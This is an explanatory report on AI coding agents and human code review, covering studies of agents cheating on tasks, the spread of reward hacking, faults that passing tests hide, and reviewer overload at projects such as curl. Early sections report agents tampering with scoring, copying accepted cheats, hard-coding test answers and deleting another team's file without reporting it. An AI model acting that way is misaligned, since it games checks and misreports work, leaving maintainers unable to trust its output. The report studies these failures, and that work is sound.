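Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how much cheating varies between AI models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, set 20 models to work as agents on ordinary tasks and counted the share of runs in which they cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there were 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space in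 storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives further rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was the highest rate and almost 80 times Astra's.

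These rates don't carry over to pull requests, because Gray Swan chose its scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, and clearing out a shared store isn't programming. The difference between models is harder to dismiss. If a maintainer receives one change from GPT-6.2 Astra and one from Gemini 3.8 Flash, both with passing tests, they have good reason to trust Astra's tests more.

Even agents that seldom cheat may cheat more often when circumstances change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. In one, Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat get accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was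 labelled as rejected.

Vaid also gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Agents on a real project read its existing code and often its history, so one merged cheat could plausibly lead to more, though Vaid's shared record of submissions was simpler than a real repository.

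Cheating also distorts the benchmarks. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that solve a task by finding information they wouldn't have in real life, and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. Epoch AI notes that a run on FrontierCode 1.1 scores zero if it consults a source containing the solution. In a real project, it would often be sensible to look up how someone else fixed the same bug, but not to rewrite the test or fake its result.

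### The faults that passing tests hide

The most common hidden fault is probably a case that nobody tested, like 3/4/2026 in the shop's date function. The case doesn't have to be an unusual input. Version 2.0 of FrontierCode emphasizes bugs that occur in two places when the report mentions only one. If the shop's gift page had its own copy of the date function, an agent could fix and test the checkout but leave every gift for a British customer with the wrong date. More tests would help here, but only if somebody thought to write them.

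More tests from the same author don't help when the author has misunderstood the task. Gao and colleagues mention a lease whose amounts were all in US dollars. The AI-written program meant to carry it out treated them as amounts of Ether, a cryptocurrency worth far more per unit. A test written with the same misunderstanding would check whether a rent of 1,000 came out as 1,000, and it would pass. In a survey of 34 people who work with such code, the faults they found hard to diagnose were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. Syntax errors were among the easiest to fix.

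The test itself can be wrong. Gao and colleagues call it a "silent horror bug" when the tests pass although the code is wrong or may be wrong, usually because of a mistake in the line that compares the actual result with the expected one. Only 9% of the studies they surveyed reported any bugs in test code. That is weak evidence for trusting AI-written tests, given that more than half the errors Leith found were in tests. He found those errors because the tests failed, and a wrong test that passes on wrong code can't be found that way.

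Code can also pass its tests and still be poorly designed, as Opus 4.8's warnings were. Poor design makes the code harder for whoever changes it next, and this shows up in later repairs, if at all.

Cheating is sometimes easier to see. If an agent rewrites a test to suit its code, the test appears in the list of changed files, and a reviewer can compare the old version with the new. But an agent could also leave the tests alone and write a date function hard-coded to return the right answer for 25/12/2026, the only date the tests use. Every test would pass, and a reviewer would have to read the code to discover that the function doesn't work for other dates.

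## What human reviewers catch and miss in AI-written code

A reviewer who reads the hard-coded date function will probably notice that it works for only one date. On GitHub, though, most pull requests opened by agents show no sign that a person has read them. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 of these pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They found no recorded review for 61%, and only AI reviewers for another 23%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

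That sounds like neglect, but people's own changes fare about the same, and a missing record proves less than it seems to.

### Agents' changes and people's changes in the same projects

Some projects review much more than others, so it's fairer to compare agents' and people's changes within the same projects. Duma and colleagues had 9,616 pull requests from agents and 5,574 from people, all from projects that received both.

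| Projects with both kinds of pull request | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| A person visibly took part | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed changes: people only | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed changes: people and AI | 34% | 22% |
| Reviewed changes: AI only | 58% | 53% |
| People's comments that instruct an agent | 26% | 2% |

Agents' changes were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's, and human reviewers took part about equally often in both. On agents' changes, though, they usually shared the work with an AI reviewer, and about a quarter of what they wrote was instructions to an agent, which isn't review by itself.

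Most of the unreviewed changes in the full sample came from the other projects, where, by subtraction, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Whether a change gets reviewed seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it, although Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

### Why no record doesn't mean no reading

Duma and colleagues count a change that someone approved without comment as unreviewed, because they could not tell it apart from one that nobody opened.

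Duma and colleagues probably missed some written reviews too. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 33,596 pull requests, using 39,122 general comments, 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 comments on particular lines. Duma and colleagues' total is also 39,122, which suggests that they counted only the general comments. If so, their figures would leave out a maintainer who criticised ten lines of a change, unless he also left a general comment.

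Watanabe and colleagues used all three parts. After removing bots and empty entries, they had feedback on 7,408 pull requests, or 22%, while Duma and colleagues saw a person take part in 16%. The 13,781 empty entries that Watanabe's team removed probably include approvals without a comment, so even 22% may be too low.

Some changes went through too fast for anyone to have read much of the code on GitHub. Half of the closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex had closed within about a minute of opening, and projects merged 83% of all Codex pull requests. For GitHub Copilot, the median time to close was 13 hours, and projects merged 43%. The timings don't show whether Codex's users read the code before opening the pull request or merged it on trust.

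### What people write about agents' code

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) collected 92,042 comments that reviewers had attached to particular lines of agents' pull requests, excluding comments by bots and by the submitters. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. For example, after an agent edited the documentation of Phoenix, a tool for evaluating AI systems, a reviewer suggested highlighting a different function because people used it more. That function was in a file the agent hadn't touched, so someone reading only the changed lines couldn't have suggested it.

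The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many such references. The odds of such a reference were about 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. People's pull requests in most of the same projects showed a similar pattern, so reviewers are filling gaps in human contributors' knowledge of the project as well as agents'.

Farrag also describes work by Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The most common theme was whether the code worked, followed by restructuring, documentation and style. This seems to differ from the older reviews that Beller and colleagues studied, where three quarters of the resulting changes only made code easier to understand and alter, though the largest of twelve themes may still be a minority of the comments, and Haider and Zimmermann had no human-written changes for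 comparison.

Rejections are a poor measure of what reviewers catch, because many have little to do with faults the reviewer found. According to Farrag, one group of researchers read agents' rejected pull requests and found that most were rejected because the reviewer abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or a build or test failed. Reviewers also turn down good code. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

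### How careful reviewers say they are

Reviewers say they are harder on AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they demanded more evidence for AI-written changes, 28% about the same and 11% less.

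One question described a change containing a part that was probably fine but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time. If an AI had written the change, 44% of respondents would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% if a person had written it. About 5% would approve the AI's change and write the doubt down, compared with 20% for the person's.

Respondents also wanted different evidence for human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests that covered the risky behaviour, at 41%, while 29% said they had to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, 24% chose tests and 55% chose reasoning through the cases themselves. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." That's a sensible rule, given how many faults AI-written tests can hide.

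Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project. About 30% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and a similar share mentioned the lack of an accountable author who could explain the work.

Although more people said that their own reasoning decides the matter, fewer said they would work through difficult logic in their heads, which is the most direct way of doing that reasoning. That share fell from 56% for human-written changes to 46% for AI-written ones. Meanwhile, the share who would run or inspect the tests rose from 52% to 65%, and the share who would rewrite part of the logic to check it rose from 11% to 21%. Running the code may replace some of the mental checking. The 55% may also partly reflect a standard that people hold rather than something they do every time.

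Surveys can push people toward cautious answers. Rahman and colleagues' respondents knew they were comparing people with AI, which invited them to report a difference, although every question let them report none. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also relies on a questionnaire and acknowledges that some of its questions mentioned low-effort AI contributions and stricter review criteria. Reviewers who have just read about low-effort AI contributions are unlikely to say that they accept them without careful review.

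### Over-acceptance

The most direct experiment in this report counted reviewers' wrong decisions. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change that included a proposal for replacement code. On sites such as GitHub, people can make these proposals during a review, and others can accept or reject them with a single action. Some participants got simple code and others complex code, and the proposal was labeled as either human or AI.

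A reviewer could err by rejecting a correct proposal or accepting an incorrect one. The paper calls the second error over-compliance. It is a type of over-acceptance, which means accepting any wrong change.

People over-accepted more often when the code was complex. Labeling the code as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues had expected complex code to strain reviewers' attention and leave them less certain, so that they would rely on the ready-made answer. The result fits that explanation but doesn't show how reviewers reached their decisions.

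The experiment found no effect of the label, but that doesn't prove there is none. Its task, accepting a small correction, is also easier than judging an agent's whole pull request. Still, the experiment was fairly large and measured the error that matters most here.

It also suggests that if AI-written code is more complex than it needs to be, reviewers will accept more of its faults, however suspicious they are of AI. Karpathy finds AI-written code bloated, and 27% of the explanations that Rahman and colleagues collected mentioned needless complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain.

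Singh and colleagues varied the label and the complexity but did not compare code that AI actually wrote with code that people wrote. Their result therefore neither supports nor refutes Depierre's claim that reviewers find fewer defects in AI-written code.

### What a label does to reading

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers adapted the files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out, so people had written all the code. They labelled some passages as written by an invented chatbot, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how people read it came from the label.

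The label made people look at the code for longer, especially when it was complicated. On one six-line passage they spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15, an increase of a third. On a more complex 25-line passage they spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more. On very short passages the label made no meaningful difference.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of participants' eye jumps between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than reading line by line. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label, even though many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

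The paper concludes that the extra time didn't make the reviews more thorough. That may be too harsh, because a reader can go over a line three times with the same short eye movements and understand it better on the third pass. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which looking longer at faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. But people who have just spotted a bug probably keep looking at it, so the extra looking may not have helped them find it.

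Twenty of the 32 said the label didn't change how they judged the code. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who already trusted AI more looked for clumsy or inconsistent code, and those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer who expected AI to get logic right and style wrong might spend the extra seconds on the function's name in the shop's date fix.

Fourteen participants also used the prompt. Some checked the code against it as a list of requirements, and others read it to learn what the code was for. Checking the code against the prompt can show that the AI built the wrong thing, but it doesn't help if the request itself was wrong. For example, the shop's bad fix would match a prompt that asked for a fix for 25/12/2026.

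Tang and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a laboratory study in which 28 students checked and repaired code written by GitHub Copilot. According to Khojah and colleagues, students who knew that an AI had written the code searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. Rahman and colleagues add that disclosure improved some measures of performance as well as effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing reviewers where code came from, but notes that a label neither verifies the code nor establishes that it is defective.

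Disclosure helped Tang's students, perhaps because they had to repair the code, which requires understanding it. Spinellis argues that a reviewer can approve a change without that understanding. The two eye-tracking studies fit his argument, but they differ in too many ways besides the task to prove it.

### Labels at a company where everyone uses AI

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code in October and November 2025. The description of each change stated whether its author had used AI. The researchers also varied the author's rank between the most junior level and principal engineer.

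Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. The author's rank did affect ratings, with the same code getting higher marks for quality, readability and security when a principal engineer had supposedly written it.

Earlier studies had found a penalty for AI. Huang and colleagues, working before the current kind of AI existed, found that 37 students accepted changes less often when a machine had supposedly written them. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't taken up AI themselves. The lack of a penalty at Microsoft is consistent with this, since 98% of the participants there used AI to write code.

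This is good news for anyone deciding whether to admit to using AI, but it doesn't show that the reviews were any good. Reviewers can treat AI-written and human-written code equally and still miss the same bugs in both. The effect of rank is more worrying. If a principal engineer submits an agent's work under her own name, reviewers may trust the code because of her experience, even if she barely read it.

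Some of the engineers may not have noticed the sentence about AI. Among the reviews with written feedback, 28 of the 238 for code with the sentence mentioned AI, compared with 7 of the 236 for code without it. So at least a few engineers had read the sentence, but Butler and colleagues had no direct check on whether the others had.

### How many planted faults people find

The clearest way to learn what reviewers miss is to put known faults into code and count how many they report. Researchers did this long before the current AI systems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier controlled experiments, several of which counted the bugs people identified. In one, 183 students did 915 reviews, and turning review into a game didn't improve their reviewing.

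Khojah and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both planted faults, but neither paper reports what share of them participants found. Khojah and colleagues put faults in every file to make the task realistic, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Butler and colleagues used three pieces of code from older review experiments, with eight planted bugs in total, and an AI-written tic-tac-toe game with no planted bugs. They report ratings and numbers of comments.

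At first, the engineers could finish a review without leaving a comment, and some left none even on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment from everyone who took part later. The engineers were experienced reviewers, and 51% of them reviewed code at least once a day. But they may do better at work, because they were volunteers in a half-hour study with a chance at a $50 gift card, and no customers depended on their reviews.

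Even a full count of the faults would have shown only how well people find old, known bugs when they think an AI helped with the code, which is not what Depierre asked. The faults that survive in AI-written code may be different, because the agent has already run its tests and fixed whatever they exposed. The planted faults in Khojah and colleagues' study included wrong variables and wrong function calls. A reviewer could be excellent at spotting those and still not think to check a date like 3/4/2026.

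A useful experiment would take real faults that agents made and their own tests missed, mix them with faults that people made in similar code, and score reviewers on both. It would also need to count false alarms. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from October 2026, still lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and over-reliance on automation as future work.

### How reviewers can be more careful and miss as much

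About 61% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents say they demand more evidence from AI, but Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of the AI label on the decisions they counted in their experiment. Both results could be accurate. It is also possible that the respondents are wrong about their own behavior or that the experiment doesn't reflect real work.

The survey's question about blocking a change is about reviewers who already have a doubt, but over-acceptance often happens when the reviewer has none. A reviewer at the shop who wonders how the date fix handles 3/4/2026 will ask about it, and a strict reviewer will block the change until he gets an answer. But even a strict reviewer won't block the change over that date if he never thinks of it.

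Suppose a reviewer gets 100 AI-written changes, 20 of them wrong. She notices something odd in ten of the wrong ones and ten of the good ones. If she is lenient, she approves most of the 20 that look odd. If she is strict, she blocks them all, which stops ten bad changes but also holds up ten good ones. The other ten bad changes look fine to her, so she approves them however strict she is. More suspicion would help her catch those only if it made her notice more problems, rather than just act more strictly on the ones she already notices.

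The looking times are consistent with this. A reviewer can look at six lines for 20 seconds instead of 15 and still think of the same cases. The 3/4/2026 fault isn't visible in any single line of the date function. To find it, a reviewer has to know about the shop's customers, and a label that names an AI doesn't provide that knowledge.

This can't be the whole explanation, because strictness alone should have affected the results of Singh and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers who turned down more AI-labelled proposals would have accepted fewer wrong ones and rejected more right ones, but neither effect had statistical support. The participants may not have become stricter when they had only a label to go on. Each saw either the human label or the AI one, so the experiment, unlike the survey, didn't prompt them to compare the two.

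Reviewers of real pull requests also have more than a label to react to. An agent's change may be very large, or come from a stranger who can't explain it. In the survey, 29% named unclear ownership among the main reasons to stop reviewing an AI-written change and ask for more information, compared with 15% for human-written changes. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, even the code with the AI sentence carried the name of an engineer who had only used AI to help. Reviewers could be relaxed about that and still be much stricter with an unknown account that submits agents' work.

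In Duma and colleagues' comparison, people took part in 30% of agents' changes and 31% of human ones, which may suggest that extra caution isn't changing much in practice. But the comparison could miss reviewers running the code on their own machines, which leaves no trace on GitHub. In the survey, that activity rose furthest in reviewers' priorities when the author was an AI.

Some kinds of caution should help reviewers notice more. A reviewer who runs the code may see something he hadn't thought to ask about. If he rewrites part of the logic, he has to decide what it should do, much as Tang's students had to understand code to repair it. Someone rewriting the date function, for example, has to decide what 3/4/2026 means. But only 21% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents would rewrite part of difficult AI-written logic, and few reviewers have time to redo some of the author's work on every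 change.

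## Whether reviewers have the time and skill to keep up

AI has made it much easier to produce code changes, but reviewers don't have any more time to read them. Even a careful reviewer can't catch faults in changes she hasn't read. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how this affects the code a team merges.

### What happens when the hours run out

Suppose a team gets N changes a week, each takes t minutes to review, and the reviewers have H hours between them. They have time for 60H/t reviews, so the share of changes they review is 60H/(Nt), or 1 if they can read everything. Suppose also that a share d of the changes is faulty, that a review catches a share c of the faulty ones, and that the team merges whatever its reviewers don't reach. The number of faulty changes that escape each week is then:

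N × d × (1 − c × share reviewed)

In an invented example, a review takes 30 minutes, the team has 50 reviewer hours a week, 10% of changes are faulty, and a review catches 60% of the faulty ones. With 100 changes a week, the reviewers have just enough time to read them all. They catch 6 of the 10 faulty changes and miss 4.

Then the team starts using coding agents and produces 200 changes a week. The reviewers still read 100, picked at random. Of the 20 faulty changes, 10 are in the unread half, and the reviewers miss 4 of the other 10, so 14 escape. To get back to 4 with the same reviewers, the team would need the share of faulty changes to fall from 10% to about 2.9%.

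| Invented case | Changes a week | Faulty changes that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read everything | 100 | 4 |
| Reviewers read half | 200 | 14 |
| Reviewers skim everything and catch 30% of faults | 200 | 14 |
| Reviewers skim everything and catch 45% of faults | 200 | 11 |
| The team doubles its reviewer hours | 200 | 8 |

Some of the increase comes from having more code. Even with twice the reviewers, 8 faulty changes would get through review, the same 4% of changes as before. With the original reviewers, the rate rises to 7%. A team that badly wants the extra features might accept that.

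Skimming every change is better than reviewing only half of them in full if reviewers find more faults in the first 15 minutes of a review than in the last 15. That seems likely for faults like a misspelt variable. It's less likely for faults like the date 3/4/2026 in the shop's date fix, which a reviewer finds by thinking about customers.

If a team instead refuses to merge anything unread, only 4 faulty changes get through, but the queue grows by 100 every week. Something like this happened to Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, which had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October (Lamb, 2026, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*).

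The model treats the length of a review as fixed, but AI may be making reviews longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The number of rounds doesn't directly measure time, but if each review took 11.8% longer, the invented team could read only about 89 changes a week.

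### Signs of overload

Reviewers say they are getting more changes, and larger ones. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. Reviews had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%. For 45%, review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and benefits from that answer.

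Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, despite the load. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, thinks they manage this by skimming. The survey offers some support for his view. In it, 58% of respondents said they understood what a change was for but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Few teams could say how much harm this does, since only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach users.

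Public GitHub data also suggest that people haven't given up on review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had dropped close to the level for people's own changes, about 14%. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The data also end before the summer, and agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September.

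Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the pressure on open-source projects directly in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, whose title refers to attacks that overload a website with requests. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests to 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025, used the first two years to project what 2025 would have looked like without the surge in AI use, and compared the projection with what happened. Projects merged pull requests from one-time contributors (people who sent a project exactly one) 18% less often than projected. They merged roughly four in ten instead of the projected half, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

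The paper's other numbers don't fit well with the idea that strangers are flooding projects with bad code. One-time contributors sent only about one in 18 of the pull requests. Together, the projects got about 520 more pull requests a week than projected, or fewer than two per project, and all but about 25 of them came from people who had contributed more than once. Some of those people may be strangers too, because the paper's definition of a one-time contributor excludes an account that sends a dozen changes in an afternoon and never returns. Lamb describes an account that opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours.

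Across all contributors, the merge rate was only about 1% below the projection. That gap is oddly small, because the shortfall was 3.5% for repeat contributors and 18% for one-time contributors, and the mix of the two barely changed. Afroz and colleagues projected each figure separately, so the percentages are probably rough. They also couldn't see who had used AI, and merge rates would fall in the same way if maintainers had become stricter.

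*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts from discussions of "AI slop", low-quality content that people produce in bulk with AI. One team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. At half an hour per request, reviewing them would take each person two and a half hours a day. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Searching for an insult finds people who are already annoyed, so the posts are better evidence of what the burden is like than of how common it is.

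*AI Slop and the Software Commons*, by the same researchers (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, here reviewers' time, because others bear most of the burden. A contributor who submits one more change gets all the credit for it, but reviewing it takes half an hour of other people's time.

### curl, before and after the slop

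The recent history of curl suggests that bad submissions are only part of the problem, so better AI alone wouldn't solve it. curl is an open-source tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. For six years, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security holes. In 2025, AI made it easy to write convincing reports of holes that didn't exist. Afroz and colleagues write that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

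Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open source. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. The project finally ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

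The bad reports then nearly disappeared, but the workload grew. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, people were sending reports at about twice the 2025 rate by April. Of these, 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. For part of October, the project received about 10 reports a day. In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg wrote that each report takes hours to days of work and that better reports take longer. A reviewer can dismiss an invented crash after seeing that the function it mentions doesn't exist, but a real vulnerability requires them to work out how serious it is and when it got into the code, fix it and write a public warning.

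At curl, better submissions took more time. Those submissions are reports, not code changes, so the capacity model applies only loosely. But in the model too, a lower share of faulty changes saves reviewers no time, because they have to read each change to find out whether it's faulty.

### Limits, closed doors and review by risk

Projects can cut the number of changes, bring in more help or choose more carefully what to read. AI reviewers might do some of the reading, and rules for submissions might shift some of the work back to submitters.

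The simplest measure is to limit the size of pull requests. A developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues described coworkers who won't review one of 500 lines or more. At 400 lines an hour, the maximum speed Depierre cites, a pull request just under 500 lines still takes more than an hour to review. Splitting a 2,000-line change into pieces leaves the same total amount to read, but it lets the reviewer stop after the first piece if the idea is wrong.

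A limit on open pull requests reduces the load, because contributors at the limit have to finish one before opening another. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that curl now allows each contributor two at a time, whether or not they use AI. He had noticed many people submitting long AI-written explanations instead of writing to the maintainers in their own words, and he suspects that some of them don't understand the changes their agents made.

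Lamb used to feel that he owed every contributor a proper review. Anyone who had learned DataFusion and its programming language well enough to open a pull request had shown commitment to the project, and he wanted to return it. Opening one with a short AI prompt doesn't show that commitment, and some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests. The project has therefore changed its process to bring reviewers' effort closer to the author's.

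Some projects go further and refuse contributions from outsiders. GitHub now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from people they have added to the project. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this limits the volume of submissions but doesn't solve the problem of trust. The attackers behind the xz backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool, released it from an account the project already trusted.

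A project that turns away casual contributors loses little code at first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up almost half of the people contributing to popular GitHub projects but only 1.73% of the commits. Some of those contributors would later have become maintainers, though, and Afroz and colleagues warn that a project can look stable for years while nobody is coming up to replace the people who run it. The same researchers asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they were likely to adopt. Tighter automated checks were the most common choice, at 73%, while 71% were likely to close suspicious submissions without review and only 34% to spread the work of sorting submissions over more people.

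curl has done the opposite for part of its work. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report security holes of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that more than 90% of recent reports were below high severity, and that the maintainers could no longer deal with them all in private. The price is that attackers may learn of minor holes a little sooner.

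Within a month, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* that the policy had given newcomers more places to start. By then, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. Only 14 people had ten or more changes merged that year, and five of them were new. Many newcomers were clearly using AI, so the policy can't fully explain the record number. The newcomers have also given Stenberg more code to review. In *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, he says people still approve every contribution by hand. Newcomers who only write code make the queue longer, and they reduce the maintainers' workload only once they start reviewing other people's code.

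curl's split by severity is one version of a broader idea, which is to match the depth of a review to the risk. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a study by the company, which makes programming tools, and Lund University. A reviewer who knows a colleague can guess which parts she found hard, or ask her. An AI model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so the only safe response is to read everything, which takes too long. The study proposes that review tools mark risk and confidence on each part of a change, so that reviewers know where to spend their time. It drew on work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, who can say what they would want from such a tool but not whether they would catch more faults with it.

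The capacity model can show roughly how much sorting by risk could help. Suppose the invented team with 200 changes reads the riskier half instead of a random half, and that half contains 16 of the 20 faulty changes. The reviewers catch 60% of the 16, so about 10 faulty changes escape instead of 14. With perfect sorting, 8 would escape, the same as if the team had doubled its reviewers. These counts could understate the benefit, because a fault in the payment system usually does more damage than one on a help page.

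All of this assumes someone can tell which changes are risky. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Gill would send changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. These rules are sensible, but the shop's six-line fix to a date function would probably have looked low-risk and gone out without human review.

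### Whether reviewers will keep their skill

More review time helps only if reviewers are skilled enough to find faults. If the share of faults that the hypothetical team catches fell from 60% to 40%, 6 faulty changes in every 100 changes would get through review instead of 4, even if the team had time to read everything.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervisors might lose their skill. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But operators keep their skill by doing the job, and automation removes that practice. They are left with the unusual cases, which take more skill than the routine ones. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated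 plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

Many of today's reviewers, like that first generation, learned by writing code themselves. A programmer who once spent a weekend repairing a database full of swapped days and months will quickly think of an ambiguous date like 3/4/2026, but someone who has always left such things to an agent may not.

Reviewing code is better practice than watching dials, though. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of how AI changes review from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. According to the theory, reviewers build skill only when they review carefully. It also predicts that reviewers with too many changes to check will review less carefully, learn less, and do worse on their next reviews. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it as hypotheses to test.

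*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on a related question. Fifty-two programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. In early trials, a quarter or more of the people who weren't supposed to use AI had used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

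The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports the difference as 17%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. However, four people ran out of time on the second task, all in the group without AI.

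The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI got better at finding errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them. Reviewers need both abilities, so the narrower gap in reading is mildly good news.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the curious ones may have done well however they used it.

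More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, according to the paper, though Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Even experienced programmers apparently learn less about a tool that is new to them when they use AI.

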